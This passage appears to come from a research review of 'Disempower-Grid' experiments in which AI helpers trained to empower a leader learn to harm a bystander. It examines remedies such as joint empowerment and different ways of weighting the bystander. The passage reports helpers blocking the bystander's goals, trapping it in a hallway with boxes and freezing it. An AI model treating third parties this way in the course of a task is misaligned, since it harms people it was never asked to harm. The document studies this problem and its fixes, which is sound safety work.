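Sometimes the helper blocks the bystander's goal by standing on it or leaving a box there. In this environment, a new goal appears only after the bystander reaches the current one, so the bystander earns no further rewards while a box remains on the goal cell.

The helper can also create a bottleneck. In one hand-designed layout, the helper frees the leader by pushing a box to the right, which traps the bystander in a hallway. The leader would have benefited just as much if the helper had stepped aside without pushing the box. The helper never pulls the box back, because trapping the bystander doesn't lower the helper's reward.

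In other cases the bystander is already trapped and the helper leaves it there. Whether this counts as harm depends on the reference point, as in the earlier example. Leaving the bystander trapped may still matter in practice, since a robot that frees one person and walks past another has chosen whom to help, even if its designers never considered the second person.

The helper can also freeze the bystander. Across the generated layouts, this ability widened the gap between the two kinds of helper. A helper that knows the leader's goal earns more reward when the leader reaches it sooner, so it benefits from freezing a bystander who might get in the way. The empowerment helper rarely benefited from freezing, probably because its estimates already assume that the bystander moves randomly.

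That assumption doesn't reliably protect the bystander. In a hand-designed layout from the 2025 version, a helper trained only on the leader's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander and did so more often as training went on. More frequent freezing went with higher empowerment for the leader and lower empowerment for the bystander.

Restricting the helper's abilities did not reliably protect the bystander. In the hand-designed layouts, a helper that could push boxes but not pull them gave the leader less empowerment than one that could do both, yet disempowered the bystander about as much. It also had fewer ways to undo a mistake, because a box pushed against a wall may be stuck there. A helper without a body can't block a doorway by standing in it, but it still disempowered the bystander by moving boxes. In the generated layouts, harm did not rise steadily with the helper's capability.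 A more capable helper can obstruct the bystander in more ways, but it also has more ways to help the leader without obstructing the bystander.

### Adding the bystander's empowerment to the reward

An obvious remedy is to reward the helper for both agents' empowerment. In the 2025 version, Yang and colleagues trained a helper on the sum

$$I(a_L;\, s_L' \mid s) + I(a_B;\, s_B' \mid s)$$

where $a_L$ and $a_B$ are the leader's and the bystander's actions, $s_L'$ and $s_B'$ are their later states, and the calculation has both of them act uniformly at random. They call this joint empowerment and credit the idea to van der Heiden and colleagues, whose measure is in fact different. It is the most information that all the agents' actions together can carry about the next state.

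The two measures can differ on whether anyone has control. Suppose two people each have a switch that reverses the state of the same lamp, and each presses it half the time. Neither person's action alone carries any information about whether the lamp ends up on, so the sum of their individual values is zero. But together their actions determine the result, so van der Heiden and colleagues' measure is 1 bit.

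Yang and colleagues trained the helper on the sum in 106 layouts where training it only on the leader's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. They expected this not to solve the problem, but it largely did. According to the main text, the bystander's empowerment rose during training in 52 per cent of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the other 48 per cent. The appendix reverses the two groups, with a rise in 51 layouts and none in 55, so about half improved by either count.

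The remedy mainly prevented the bystander from losing empowerment, and the improvements were modest. In the layouts where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended about 2 per cent higher than with a random helper. In the others, it ended 0.6 per cent lower, which was not a statistically significant difference.

Across the 106 layouts, the leader earned significantly less reward with a helper trained on joint empowerment than with one trained on the leader's empowerment alone, while the bystander earned significantly more. In the original layout, on which the others were based, both agents still had more reward and more empowerment than with a random helper, so the leader still benefited from the help, though it got less of it. The 2025 conference abstract had announced extensions that empower one person without harming another. Joint empowerment fits that description only if reducing the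 help the leader gets doesn't count as harm.

### Where the 106 layouts came from

The empowerment helper disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 layouts in one set, or 96 per cent. The same kind of helper did so in at most 56 per cent of the generated layouts in the main table. The rates differ because the researchers built the two sets differently.

All 110 layouts are variations of the single hand-designed grid with the hallway. Yang and colleagues moved the goals and a key but kept the walls, the boxes and the agents' starting positions. They had designed that grid to contain a bottleneck, and the leader starts trapped in a corner. In all four exceptions, a goal in the hallway prevented the helper from pushing the box across it.

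According to the appendix, the bystander in a layout was counted as disempowered if the leader's average empowerment was higher in the last five rounds of training than in the first five, and the bystander's was lower.

The 96 per cent therefore shows that harm in this grid hardly depends on where the goals are, including when the leader and the bystander have different goals, but not how often a new layout would cause harm. The test of joint empowerment also covers only one floor plan, and only the versions in which the bystander had already lost out, so it doesn't show how much worse off the remedy would leave the leader in a layout where the bystander was never at risk.

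### How much weight to give the bystander

Joint empowerment gives both agents equal weight, which is more than the hallway requires. The leader gains nothing there from the box being in the bystander's way, so even a very small weight on the bystander's empowerment would make the helper step aside without pushing the box.

The weight matters more when the two agents' interests conflict. Suppose one arrangement of boxes gives the leader 3 bits and the bystander 1, and another gives them 2.5 and 2. With equal weights the helper picks the second, which totals 4.5 bits rather than 4. If the bystander's weight is less than half the leader's, it picks the first. A designer could use a low weight to prevent pointless harm while keeping most of the help, but would still have to decide how much of the bystander's freedom the leader may take.

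In a sum, a large gain for one person can also offset a serious loss to another. If the leader goes from 2 bits to 3.5 and the bystander from 2 bits to 1, the total rises. Heitzig and Potham propose an aggregate that gives extra weight to whoever has the least power. If that weighting is strong enough, no gain to a few others can make up for taking a person's last bit.

*Be Considerate* offers two other ways for an agent to take others' expected reward into account. One counts only the expected reward of whoever would be worst off. Applied to empowerment, this rule would protect a bystander with few options, but a helper could end up working mainly for the bystander if the leader always had more options.

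The other rule penalizes the agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, without rewarding it for making them better off. This fits an assistant with one intended user, because the helper would have no reason to neglect the leader to improve the bystander's position. The rule would discourage the helper from blocking the hallway, but it would not give the helper a reason to free a bystander who was trapped from the start. The paper also warns that an agent might still do harm and then just enough good to offset it.

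All of these rules require the helper to know something about the bystander. Yang and colleagues note that joint empowerment would be difficult to use with many bystanders, because the helper has to know what actions each of them can take. A household robot may know its owner's habits well but not know what actions a visitor can take.

### Helpers that maximize choice

The rates for the generated layouts compare empowerment-maximizing helpers with goal-informed ones and don't include a separate figure for helpers that use the choice scores. The 2025 version reports that helpers given any of four objectives that don't use the leader's goal disempowered the bystander in the hand-designed layouts, and its conclusion refers to maximizing a person's "empowerment or choice". It is still unknown how often the 2022 helper would disempower a bystander in new layouts.

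The same incentive exists with discrete choice, entropic choice and immediate choice, because none of them includes the bystander's options. A simple count shows how a helper could gain by confining someone. Suppose the leader is in a ten-cell hall that contains one box. On one side of the hall is a one-cell closet, and on the other is a doorway cell leading to a five-cell room. The bystander wanders around the hall and is in the doorway a fifth of the time.

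When the bystander is elsewhere in the hall, the leader can reach 14 cells. When it stands in the doorway, it blocks the room and the leader can reach only 9, so the average is 13. If the helper uses the box to shut the bystander in the closet, the leader loses the closet but can always reach the room, which leaves 14 cells. A helper that maximizes discrete choice over a long enough horizon would therefore prefer to keep the bystander locked up.

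Entropic choice also depends on whose positions count as part of the state. If the leader is equally likely to be in either of two cells and the bystander is independently equally likely to be in any of four, the entropy of the leader's position is 1 bit, but the entropy of both positions together is 3 bits. A helper rewarded for the joint entropy would have a reason to leave the bystander free to move, but only because the reward counts the bystander's movements as the leader's choice. Conditioning on the helper's own actions, as Franzmeyer and colleagues do, wouldn't correct this error. Scoring only the leader's position would correct it, but would also remove the bystander's accidental protection.

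Maximizing the leader's choice can also help a bystander by accident. A door that the helper holds open for the leader is open to everyone, and a helper with a longer horizon has a reason to keep distant passages clear. Conflict is more likely where only one agent fits at a time, or where the bystander's presence leaves the leader less space.

### Agents that never adapt

In Disempower-Grid, the leader and the bystander train only with a helper that acts at random, and their policies are fixed before the helper's own training begins. The bystander therefore keeps following the same policy however many times the helper blocks its usual route. Yang and colleagues made this simplification to isolate the helper's effect.

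A person who found the hallway blocked would respond, and their response could reduce the loss or add to it. They may learn another route or ask the helper to move the box. Or they may stop using the hallway altogether and keep missing out after the box is gone. If they learn to keep out of the leader's way, the helper may no longer need to block them, and its behaviour will look harmless from then on.

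The leader might also adapt, either by noticing that the helper has trapped a colleague and asking it to stop, or by coming to rely on having the hallway to itself. In the experiments, the leader has no concern for the bystander, so the helper would get no sign of disapproval even if it could learn from one.

The suite also has only one helper. If two colleagues each had their own helper, each colleague would be a bystander to the other's helper, and the two helpers could keep pushing the same box back and forth.
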